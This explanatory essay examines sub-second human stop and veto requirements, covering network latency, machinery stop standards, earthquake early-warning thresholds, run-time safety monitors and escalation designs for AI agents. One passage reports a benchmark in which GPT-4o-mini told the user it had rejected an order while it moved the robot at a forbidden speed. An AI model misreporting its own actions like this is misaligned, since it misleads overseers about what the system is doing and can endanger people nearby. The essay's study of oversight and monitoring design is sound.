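Network delay is negligible over a short cable. *Starlink in Northern Europe* (2025) reports a median round trip of 0.028 milliseconds over a terrestrial connection to a server in the same city, Oulu, Finland. The round trip to the same server took 90 milliseconds by Starlink satellite because the data travelled to Frankfurt and back.

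Starlink's satellites orbit at about 550 km. Geostationary satellites orbit at 35,786 km, according to *A First Look at Starlink In-Flight Performance* (2025). With a geostationary satellite, a video image has to travel up to the satellite and down to the operator, and the command has to make the same trip back. The four legs add up to at least 143,000 km, which takes light 0.48 seconds. That leaves just over half of a one-second limit for the camera, the operator and the motor.

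Emergency services are interested in satellites because an earthquake or flood can destroy mobile masts. In a city, however, buildings block the view of the sky. *Towards Reliable Connectivity* (Ramírez-Arroyo, Peñaherrera-Pulla and Mogensen, 2025) tested Starlink and OneWeb terminals on drives around central Copenhagen. Each service alone had an outage probability of roughly 12% to 21%. Using both reduced it to 2%, which is still far too high for a stop command that has to arrive every time.

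Mobile and satellite links perform worst when they switch from one mast or satellite to the next. On Taipei's metro, up to 96% of incoming data losses occurred around these handovers, according to *Measurement-Driven Early Warning for Resilient 5G NSA Railway Networks* (2025). Starlink works in 15-second periods, and *Statistical Characterization and Prediction of E2E Latency over LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) describes spikes in delay at the boundaries between them. Sending data through several mobile operators at once helps with the slowest cases, but *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) concludes that it can't fully make up for poor signal and frequent handovers.

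### From accepted command to finished stop

Even over a perfect link, the controller usually accepts a command within milliseconds, but the physical effect takes longer to complete.

The sensor manufacturer Dadisick (2026) gives a typical total stopping time of 0.1 to 0.3 seconds for factory machinery behind a light curtain, though heavy presses and large robots can take longer.

By contrast, a train travelling at 100 km/h and braking steadily at 1 m/s² needs 28 seconds and 386 metres to stop. One second after the brakes engage, it is still moving at 96 km/h.

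A motor-driven valve that takes 30 seconds to close is only about 3% closed after one second. Engineers may choose a slow valve because suddenly stopping a long column of liquid creates a pressure surge that can burst the pipe.

A recall order to a patrol car takes effect only when the officers hear it and turn back. According to the times in the lawsuit, a recall in Baltimore County would have had about two minutes to reach them.

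The train could meet a one-second limit for engaging its brakes. If the limit instead covered the time until the train stopped, the train would miss it by about 27 seconds, and no manufacturer could do much to reduce that delay.

### What an emergency stop does

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), known as ISO 13850, requires that a single human action start a machine's emergency stop. The stop function must always be available and override every other operation, without impairing protection such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. A separate identity check would be hard to reconcile with the single-action requirement.

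ISO also requires emergency stops to be designed so that the person pressing the button doesn't have to consider the consequences first. This is a large part of why an emergency stop can be quick. But a guard has to consider the consequences before cancelling a lockdown.

The button starts one of several kinds of stop, which engineers call stop categories. The 2006 edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), allows categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, and Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* lists a third for machinery in general:

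- **Category 0** removes power at once, or disconnects the dangerous part from its motor.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the machine brakes in a controlled way, then removes it.
- **Category 2** brakes in a controlled way and leaves the power on.

After a category 0 stop cuts the power, a heavy saw blade without a brake keeps spinning for a long time. A category 1 stop can use the motor to slow the blade and may finish sooner. Under the 2006 edition, the choice between the two depends on a risk assessment of the machine.

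### A distance instead of a deadline

For sensors that stop a machine when somebody approaches, engineers don't set one deadline for all machines. They calculate how far the sensor must be from the danger. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary by a maker of safety equipment, gives the 2024 formula as

*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*ds + *Z*,

where *S* is the distance from the sensor to the danger and *K* is the speed at which a person approaches, 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm. *T* is the total stopping time. *D*ds allows for how far someone can reach past the sensor before it reacts, and *Z* for things like measurement error and weakening brakes.

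Take a row of light beams across the entrance to a robot's enclosure. A person walks in at 1,600 mm/s. An older version of the formula in ManualsLib's *Calculation formula for safety distance S in accordance with EN 999* adds 850 mm for the length of an arm. With that supplement, and with *Z* at zero for simplicity, the distances are:

| Total stopping time | Distance from beams to robot |
|---|---|
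| 0.1 s | 1.01 m |
| 0.3 s | 1.33 m |
| 1 s | 2.45 m |
| 2 s | 4.05 m |

The formula also gives the longest allowable stopping time for the available space. If the factory has only two metres, the robot must stop within 0.72 seconds, so a one-second limit would let it hit someone. With five metres, the robot can take 2.6 seconds, and a one-second limit would be needlessly strict. This is the same idea as deriving a time limit from the hazard, except that the available time is calculated from a measured distance.

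The light beams in the older example react in 5 milliseconds. If a colleague with a stop button replaced them and took 1.12 seconds to press it, the safe distance would grow by about 1.8 metres. That time is the average for drivers who flashed their headlights at a signal they had been told to expect, so the distance would still be too short for a colleague who was slower than average. ISO 13850 therefore prohibits using an emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards.

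### Too slow to stop a robot

Software alone can use up the second if a language model interprets the situation. In their benchmark *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) tested four models as the controller of a humanoid robot. Each model receives an order such as "Move forward at 50% speed", checks the robot's sensors and calls its movement functions. Five safety rules override any order. For example, the robot must stop if a person is within half a metre, and it must not move once its camera has disconnected. The researchers used a 500-millisecond window to judge compliance with the camera rule.

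The main results come from text commands with artificial sensor readings rather than from a walking robot. Each model worked through five sessions of 100 commands with the full conversation in its memory:

| Model | Median delay | 95% of delays were below | Safety violations in 500 commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (cloud) | 4.4 s | 13.0 s | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (cloud) | 4.9 s | 9.9 s | 4 |
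| Gemini 2.5 Flash (cloud) | 5.9 s | 8.5 s | 0 |
| qwen3:8b (local computer) | 1.26 s | 1.66 s | 156 |

The cloud models were roughly an order of magnitude slower than the 500 milliseconds, but the local model was only about two and a half times slower, although Bajrami and colleagues write that even the fastest model was an order of magnitude slower. The local model was also by far the least safe, so its speed would not have justified choosing it. The delays include several sensor queries per command and waiting time when a provider limited traffic. The models are small and some were already old by 2026, so newer ones may respond faster.

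Bajrami and colleagues give fixed safety limits to simple monitors on board the robot for reliability as well as speed. GPT-4o-mini once generated a message saying it had rejected an order while it moved the robot at the forbidden speed. In an early test, Gemini called the stop function hundreds of times without ever finishing its answer, which left the robot unresponsive. A monitor only compares a measured distance with a fixed number, in the same way every time. It needs no network, and an engineer can calculate its longest possible delay in advance. Bajrami and colleagues would keep language models for matters that are hard to reduce to a number, such as not handing someone a tool blade first. For the same reasons, a stop button should be wired to bypass the model.

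### Two time budgets

The next table adds up the whole chain for two operators who stop the same small machine. The prepared operator sits near it, has already logged in, and has one button for one alarm. The unprepared operator sees the machine through a camera over a mobile network, has to work out what the alarm means, and must pass a face check before pressing the button. All times are in seconds.

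| Step | Prepared, typical | Prepared, slow | Unprepared, typical | Unprepared, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor or camera to screen | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Notice, decide and press | 0.23 | 1.38 | 5.5 | 25.7 |
| Biometric check | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 30 |
| Process and send the command | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Machine stops | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **0.45** | **1.72** | **8.23** | **56.42** |

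The human and biometric times come from studies of other tasks, so they are stand-ins:

- The prepared operator's 0.23 seconds is the average simple reaction time, and 1.38 is the time by which 85% of drivers had flashed their headlights at the announced signal.
- The unprepared operator's 5.5 seconds is how long people take to compare two photographs of faces without time pressure, and 25.7 is the slowest driver's time to resume control.
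- The face check takes 2.3 seconds in the quickest of the recent government results and 30 at the FIDO Alliance's limit for one transaction.

One camera time is the median from Provost and colleagues, and the other is two standard deviations above the average in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*. The slow time for sending a command is the 95th-percentile round-trip time on the drone's public network. The machine's 0.2 seconds is the middle of Dadisick's range. The slow values are unlikely to all occur together, so the slow totals are a pessimistic case rather than a forecast.

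Applied to the four meanings of "sub-second", the budgets give these results:

| Meaning of "under a second" | Prepared, typical | Prepared, slow | Unprepared, typical | Unprepared, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine response | 0.21 s: passes | 0.32 s: passes | 0.24 s: passes | 0.45 s: passes |
| Human reaction | 0.23 s: passes | 1.38 s: fails | 7.8 s: fails | 55.7 s: fails |
| One-second veto window | 0.25 s: passes | 0.42 s too late | 7.0 s too late | 55.1 s too late |
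| Whole chain | 0.45 s: passes | 1.72 s: fails | 8.2 s: fails | 56.4 s: fails |

The prepared operator meets all four requirements on a typical attempt, but when that operator is slow, only the machine's requirement is still met. The unprepared operator never meets any of the other three. Perfect cameras, networks and motors would save the unprepared operator less than half a second out of eight, while moving the face check to the start of the shift would save 2.3 seconds.

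The machine responds within a second for the unprepared operator only because the face check comes before the button press. If pressing the button started the check, the machine's response would include the check, take about 2.5 seconds and fail. A manufacturer could therefore change the result by reordering these two steps, without changing the equipment.

### How a laboratory would test it

A laboratory can verify the machine's response time without an operator. It would first define the events that start and stop the clock, such as the button's contacts opening and the motor shaft coming to rest. It would then set up a sensor to detect each event and synchronise the sensors' clocks. Provost and colleagues used GPS signals to keep their two computers synchronised to within about 0.01 milliseconds. They also measured their method's error by mounting both gyroscopes on the same wheel, where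 the delay should have been zero. They recorded an average delay of 3.5 milliseconds and a maximum of 7.4.

Sensor placement affects the measured delay far more than the clock does. In an earlier test, Provost and colleagues used a magnet on the wheel instead of gyroscopes and measured a median steering delay of almost 800 milliseconds, compared with 311 in the later test. They attribute the difference to how each method detected the start of the movement. With the video delay added, the earlier figure would put the car very close to a one-second limit, while the later figure appears to leave half a second to spare.

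The laboratory would then repeat the test under bad conditions, such as the heaviest load, the highest speed, worn brakes and a busy network, and compare the slowest result with the limit. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, defines response time as a maximum, typically including a tolerance. According to Pilz, engineers measuring the total stopping time have to use the highest of ten measurements.

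Ten tests may be enough for a brake, which behaves much the same each time, but they aren't enough for a mobile network. If 5% of commands arrive late, there is a 60% chance that ten tests will include no late commands.

An average and a standard deviation can mislead too. On the drone's public network, the command round trip averaged 98 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 11. If the delays followed a normal distribution, 95% of them would be below 116 milliseconds, but Mehmood and colleagues found that the actual 95th percentile was 150 milliseconds. They also grouped the data into one-second windows, which can hide a single very slow message, and that message could be a stop command.

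Testing can't guarantee a maximum network delay, because the next command may coincide with a handover that no test included. Engineers can instead have the console send permission to run several times a second. Pressing the stop button ends these signals, and the machine starts to stop by itself if no fresh permission arrives for, say, 0.3 seconds. If it takes another 0.3 seconds to come to rest, it stops within 0.6 seconds even if the network fails completely.

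However, any delay longer than the timeout causes a false stop. In the drone trials, the round trip exceeded 150 milliseconds in about 5% of the one-second windows, so a 150-millisecond timeout on the round trip could cause about three false stops a minute. A longer timeout avoids these but uses up more of the second. The method also works only for machines that are safe when they stop.

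## How can people keep authority over systems faster than they are?

When a system has to act before anyone can judge the situation, people can still decide beforehand what it may do and afterwards whether to change its rules. These are their only options in earthquake early warning. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) write in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* that neither scientists nor emergency managers have time to approve an alert before it goes out.

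### A warning that nobody can approve

Earthquake early warning systems detect earthquakes that have already started rather than predicting them. Seismometers near the source detect the first waves and send signals to a computer much faster than the shaking travels through the ground. In ShakeAlert, the system for California, Oregon and Washington, software estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude, uses a formula to predict the shaking at each place, and sends alerts wherever the prediction exceeds a threshold. Other systems act without predicting the shaking. For example, a sensor beside a railway line triggers the brakes when the ground there moves strongly enough.

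Earthquake alerts give people a few seconds to a few tens of seconds of warning. On 9 December 2024, a magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck 63 km east of Carson City, Nevada, and ShakeAlert issued its first message 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began. The strong waves travel at about 3.5 km per second, so they had already covered about 57 km and were less than two seconds from Carson City. A person who took one second to approve the alert would have used more than half of the remaining warning time.

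At San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), trackside sensors used to ring a bell in the control centre, and supervisors decided whether to radio the drivers to stop. BART then let its own sensors start the braking, and in 2012 it added data from more than 200 stations across Northern California. A BART manager described the change as "taking the person out of the loop".

### Choosing the threshold

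People now decide when they set the threshold. *A Framework for Evaluating Earthquake Early Warning for an Infrastructure Network* (2021) simulates 1,000 years of earthquakes around BART's tracks. It assumes that shaking above 120 gal, or about 12% of gravity, can damage the track. The table shows the results of braking all trains when the shaking forecast anywhere on the network exceeds different thresholds.

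| Alert threshold | Stops | Average warning | Average warning where shaking is damaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gal | About 35 a decade | 11.7 s | 7.5 s |
| 40 gal | About 10 a decade | 8.4 s | – |
| 120 gal | About 2 a decade | 7.1 s | 3.3 s |

These are best-case times, because the simulation assumes perfect forecasts and no computing delays. Lowering the threshold from 120 to 10 gal gives trains 4.2 more seconds where the track is in danger, enough to slow by another 13 mph, but adds about 33 stops a decade. At 40 gal, which Japan's bullet trains originally used, 78% of stops would be precautionary, meaning no damaging shaking anywhere on the network.

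Whether the extra stops are worthwhile depends on what they cost. In the study's example, running over a mile of damaged track has a 50% chance of causing a $1.6 million derailment, an expected loss of $800,000, while a needless stop costs $1,000. Around that ratio of 800 to 1, forecasts with a lower threshold start to do better than trackside sensors set at the damage level, but the sensors are better if stops are relatively more expensive. The railway has to decide what a derailment and a delay are worth, and software can then apply the ratio in milliseconds.

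Even with complete information about an earthquake, software would make mistakes, because the ground often shakes twice or half as hard as the formula predicts. Minson and colleagues treat a factor of two as one standard deviation. If the forecast is 5% of gravity and damage starts at 10%, about one such earthquake in six does damage without an alert. Weak earthquakes are so common that these misses add up. In a simulation with both the alert threshold and the damage level at 20% of gravity, and leaving out the many small earthquakes that rightly caused no alert, 63% of outcomes were missed alerts, 25% were correct alerts and 12% were false alerts. Minson and colleagues therefore advise users who can tolerate false alerts to set the threshold well below the level that does damage.

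ShakeAlert's operators have lowered their alert threshold since the system went live in 2018. Phones now receive alerts for shaking classed as "weak", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026). People in Oakland and Berkeley therefore received alerts for a distant magnitude 5.6 earthquake that they barely felt. A phone owner can ignore such an alert, but a factory that shut down at the same threshold would lose production each time.

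### The earthquake that did not happen

Faulty equipment can also cause a false alert. At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City that had not happened. Phones received the warning as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles away. *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada* (Fang, 2025) reports that the US Geological Survey (USGS), which runs the system, cancelled the alert several minutes later. Shaking from a real earthquake would have ended by then.

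USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation. The software misread signals from five seismometers as one earthquake. Three produced false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres had malfunctioned. The fourth was faulty, and the fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise. SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) repeats an earlier suggestion that a faulty power system at one station was to blame. That fault may have disrupted the communications.

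Requiring several stations to agree protects against a broken sensor only if the stations fail independently, and three of these five shared a fault. The software could wait for more stations, but waiting shortens the warning for people close to a real earthquake. A duty officer might not have caught the mistake either, because a real earthquake of almost the same size had struck the area a year earlier.

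Such alerts are rare. California's MyShake app had sent alerts for 194 earthquakes by June 2026, according to *California's earthquake warning system notified over one million people*, a press release from the governor's office published by EIN Presswire. The effect of such an alert depends on what receives it. A phone user is frightened and may trust the next warning less, while a railway loses a few minutes of service.

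In a letter sent six days after the alert, *USGS Earthquake Alert Inquiry* (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025), members of Congress also asked about the criteria for sending alerts. USGS says it will change how its software recognises false triggers. However, SFist reports that in March 2026 the agency's automatic detection system listed several more earthquakes that hadn't happened, this time without setting off phone alarms.

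### Limits that a monitor enforces

People can also decide in advance what a system must never do. Hobbs and Li describe run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor checks each command from a more complicated controller and changes any command that would break a safety rule. The controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, as long as engineers understand the monitor completely.

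The F-16's ground collision system is a monitor of this kind. It contains no machine learning, and the complicated controller it checks is the pilot. Its designers ranked its requirements: first do no harm, then do not interfere, then prevent collisions. In one study, a pilot said a single mistake by the system would probably make pilots switch it off.

According to Manheim and Homewood, engineers can rely on such limits alone only if they formally describe all the relevant systems and every situation in which the limits must hold. If the surroundings change, or the system's range of actions is open-ended, the limits may no longer prevent the failures that matter. For example, a monitor can easily keep a police drone 50 metres from every building, but a fire crew may need the drone at a window. Someone then needs the authority to relax the limit and enough time to do it.

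### A safe step first

If the first step is easy to undo, a system can take it immediately and leave the next decision to a person. BART's computers slow the trains to 26 mph with ordinary braking instead of making an emergency stop. Supervisors then decide whether the trains have to stop completely. BART trains can slow by 3 mph per second, so going from 50 to 26 mph takes eight seconds, about the average warning time at the 40-gal threshold. The supervisors have minutes to decide, and a false alert delays passengers only briefly.

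Metrolink, the commuter railway around Los Angeles, also connects ShakeAlert to its train controls. In April 2025 a magnitude 5.2 earthquake halted three of its trains, according to Mass Transit's *Metrolink to deploy Earthquake Early Warning System during worldwide earthquake drill*. Inspectors also use the warning data to find the track they need to check before normal service resumes.

It is hard to find a step that is safe everywhere. BART's *Earthquake Safety* explains that trains wait for at least five minutes after an earthquake, except in the Transbay Tube under San Francisco Bay and in the Caldecott Tunnel. Rescuing passengers would presumably be harder there. Some responses, such as flooding a room with fire-suppressing gas, have no harmless provisional version. A school lockdown is easier to divide. Software could lock the outside doors at once, keep the exits usable, and leave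 the decision about armed police to staff.

A safe first step can also be temporary. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) wants people to be able to interrupt automation without shutting it down. In his example, a driver sees small children approaching a car that is parking itself and pauses it until they have passed, after which it carries on. Because the interruption ends by itself, nobody can forget to switch the automation back on. In an emergency, though, a pause that ends after a fixed time is dangerous if the hazard remains. BART treats its five minutes as a minimum, and control centre staff check for alarms and reports of damage before drivers move the trains.

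### How long can a veto window last?

A veto window delays every response, including the ones that are needed, so it has to prevent enough mistakes to make up for the delay. It does more good than harm if

(1 − *p*) × *q* × *F* > *p* × (*D* + *m* × *L*).

Here *p* is the share of alarms that are real. The left side is the harm prevented, where *q* is the share of false alarms the operator cancels in time and *F* is the harm each would have done. The right side is the harm added, where *D* is the harm from delaying a needed response, *m* is the share of needed responses the operator wrongly cancels, and *L* is the further harm from each wrong cancellation.

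A longer window usually gives the operator more chance to judge correctly, which raises *q* and lowers *m*, but it also raises *D*. The best length is the point at which another second would do more harm than it prevented. The window plus the machine's response time must also fit within the time available.

The BART simulation provides numbers for *D*. Suppose a train is travelling at 50 mph and has 3.3 seconds of warning before damaging shaking arrives. The train doesn't start to brake until the veto window ends.

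| Veto window | Warning left for braking | Speed when shaking arrives | Distance travelled afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 s | 40 mph | 120 m |
| 1 s | 2.3 s | 43 mph | 138 m |
| 3 s | 0.3 s | 49 mph | 180 m |
| 5 s | None | 50 mph | 224 m |

At $800,000 a mile, each metre of damaged track costs about $500, so a one-second window adds about $9,000 in expected losses for this one train whenever the earthquake is real. Cancelling a needless stop saves $1,000. Even if the operator never makes a mistake, the window saves money overall only if there are more than nine false alerts for every real one. If the operator can recognise only one false alert in ten within a second, there would have to be more than 90 false alerts for every real one.

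BART's precautionary stops don't count as false alerts here, because an operator can't tell within a second whether a small earthquake will turn into a damaging one. The remaining false alerts are mainly technical faults like the one in Nevada, which are much too rare to justify the intervention window.

Gun detection has a much higher share of false alarms. In Baltimore County, fewer than 1% of alerts required a call to the police. Suppose that exactly 1% are real and that staff always judge correctly. A two-minute check before sending the police is then worthwhile if the delay in a real shooting does less than 99 times the harm of sending armed officers to an innocent student. That is far from certain, since several people can die in two minutes. A 20-second check would be easier to justify if staff could still recognise most false alerts in that time.

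The window is useless if the operator doesn't know it has begun, as happened with the one-second delay in Tempe. The system also needs a default for when nobody responds. If it acts by default, an operator who has left the room has in effect approved the action.

### Reading the brain instead of the hand

Engineers have also tried to speed up human responses by detecting a decision in brain activity before the body acts on it. In 2011, Haufe and colleagues recorded electrical signals from the scalps of 18 people in a driving simulator. Their software could detect emergency braking about 130 milliseconds earlier than a system that relied on pedal movement. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 3.6 metres in that time.

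Another approach uses the signal the brain produces when a person notices an error. In a 2018 experiment by DelPreto and colleagues at MIT, seven people supervised a robot that had to choose the right target. The robot stopped when their brain signals indicated an error, and they corrected it with a hand gesture, which sensors read from their arm muscles. The share of correct choices rose from about 70% to 97%. A guard on a night shift would be much harder to monitor reliably than these participants, who wore electrodes and watched for one kind of error in a laboratory.

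False detections would be a serious problem in continuous use. If software checked an operator's brain activity ten times a second and wrongly detected an intention to stop in only 0.1% of checks, it would make 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift and stop the system by mistake 288 times.

The possible gain is also small. A brain signal can save a fraction of a second at the end of a decision, but people take five or six seconds to compare two faces. The signal can't reveal that an alarm is false before the operator has noticed.

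### Stopping to ask

A system can also act by itself within set limits and ask a person only when it reaches them, as a car does under UN Regulation 157. Sato (2026), in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposes a general version for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. It works as follows:

1. The agent reaches a limit, for example because a policy requires approval or because it reports that it is too uncertain to continue.
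2. A separate control program, which the agent can't bypass, blocks all its further actions. The agent may still read data and make plans.
3. The program sends a request to the first person on a list, who has at least 60 seconds to answer. The person can approve the action, approve it with conditions, redirect the agent, end the session or ask for more time.
4. If nobody answers, the program does what its operators decided beforehand. It can ask the next person, suspend the task or end the session. It can also approve some actions automatically, but never those that the operators have classed as high-value.

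The control program accepts a decision only if it carries the digital signature of someone on the list. Each person has at least a minute to answer, so this authentication does little harm, but the process is too slow for many emergencies. If three people in a row fail to answer, at least three minutes pass before the system moves on. Blocking all actions is also dangerous when the system has to keep acting, as a drone in flight does.

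Sato's proposal also treats very fast approval as a warning sign. In one scenario, an employee faces 47 requests in 90 minutes, and the time spent on each approval falls from 45 seconds to under three. The program flags the employee as tired, blocks further approvals and imposes a 30-minute rest. A sub-second rule would require operators to work at a speed that this design treats as evidence of careless checking. If an emergency centre had only one operator on duty, the enforced rest would leave nobody to approve requests.

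An attacker could freeze the system by repeatedly triggering requests, so Sato requires a limit on how often an agent can make them. Telling genuine from nominal oversight is perhaps the hardest part of the problem, and the proposal leaves it to a later document.

Sato's draft is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It has no official standing as a standard. A June 2026 copy of its status page lists it as an individual submission that no group there had taken up. The version of 5 September 2026 expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new one replaces it. The draft's scenarios, such as an oncologist approving a round of chemotherapy, are illustrations rather than reports from actual use.

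### Whether a limit set in advance is human control

People disagree about whether someone who sets a limit in January can control what the system does in June, but Manheim and Homewood's definitions support the view that they can. Manheim and Homewood define control as operational measures, taken before or during an action, that prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of policy, and it detects failures, repairs them or creates incentives to avoid them. An enforced alert threshold is therefore control, even though nobody is present when it takes effect, and the inquiry into the Nevada alert is oversight. However, Manheim and Homewood warn that preset limits can be harder to get right than a person's review of each output.

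Khaleej Times' *People make the call* (2026) reports that crisis managers at a panel in Abu Dhabi took the opposite view. Saif Al Dhaheri, who directs the national operations centre at the United Arab Emirates' emergency authority, accepts automation for low-level responses but wants people to decide when the consequences are serious. His teams often had only 90 seconds to act against missiles and drones, and people still made the decision. Oleksandr Balanutsa, Ukraine's ambassador to the UAE, argued that responsibility for a wrong recommendation "lies with the person who presses the button".

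The panel's best evidence was a case where operators delayed an interception because there were civilians below. A rule written months earlier might not have allowed for the civilians. But 90 seconds is much longer than one second, and the Patriot crew made a mistake even with a minute to act. Another panel member, the retired British general Ben Kite, said that most failures in a crisis come from misinterpreting information rather than lacking it, and that pressure strengthens people's biases.

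Herrmann's position is between the two. He considers the power to review inseparable from the power to intervene, and he wants people to be able to veto a machine's decisions. But he also thinks intervention should be an exception, and that if people have to correct a system repeatedly, its owner should reconfigure or replace it. Harel, in *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design*, a self-published analysis of transport accidents, would let automation override a person only when an accident is imminent and immediate action is essential to prevent it. That principle is sensible, but the automation could also misjudge whether the danger is immediate.

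Much of the disagreement depends on what a person at the controls could notice that the system's rule leaves out. An operator might see civilians under a missile's path, and if the design gives her no chance to act on that, people have lost real control over the system. Someone asked to approve an earthquake alert would see the same sensor readings as the software and have almost no time to read them, so requiring approval would delay the alert without improving the decision.

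A limit set in advance can also stay in force after the reasons for it no longer apply, as with the three-second reaction time in American autopilot tests. People keep control of such a limit only if a named person is responsible for it, sees how often it fails and has the power to change it.
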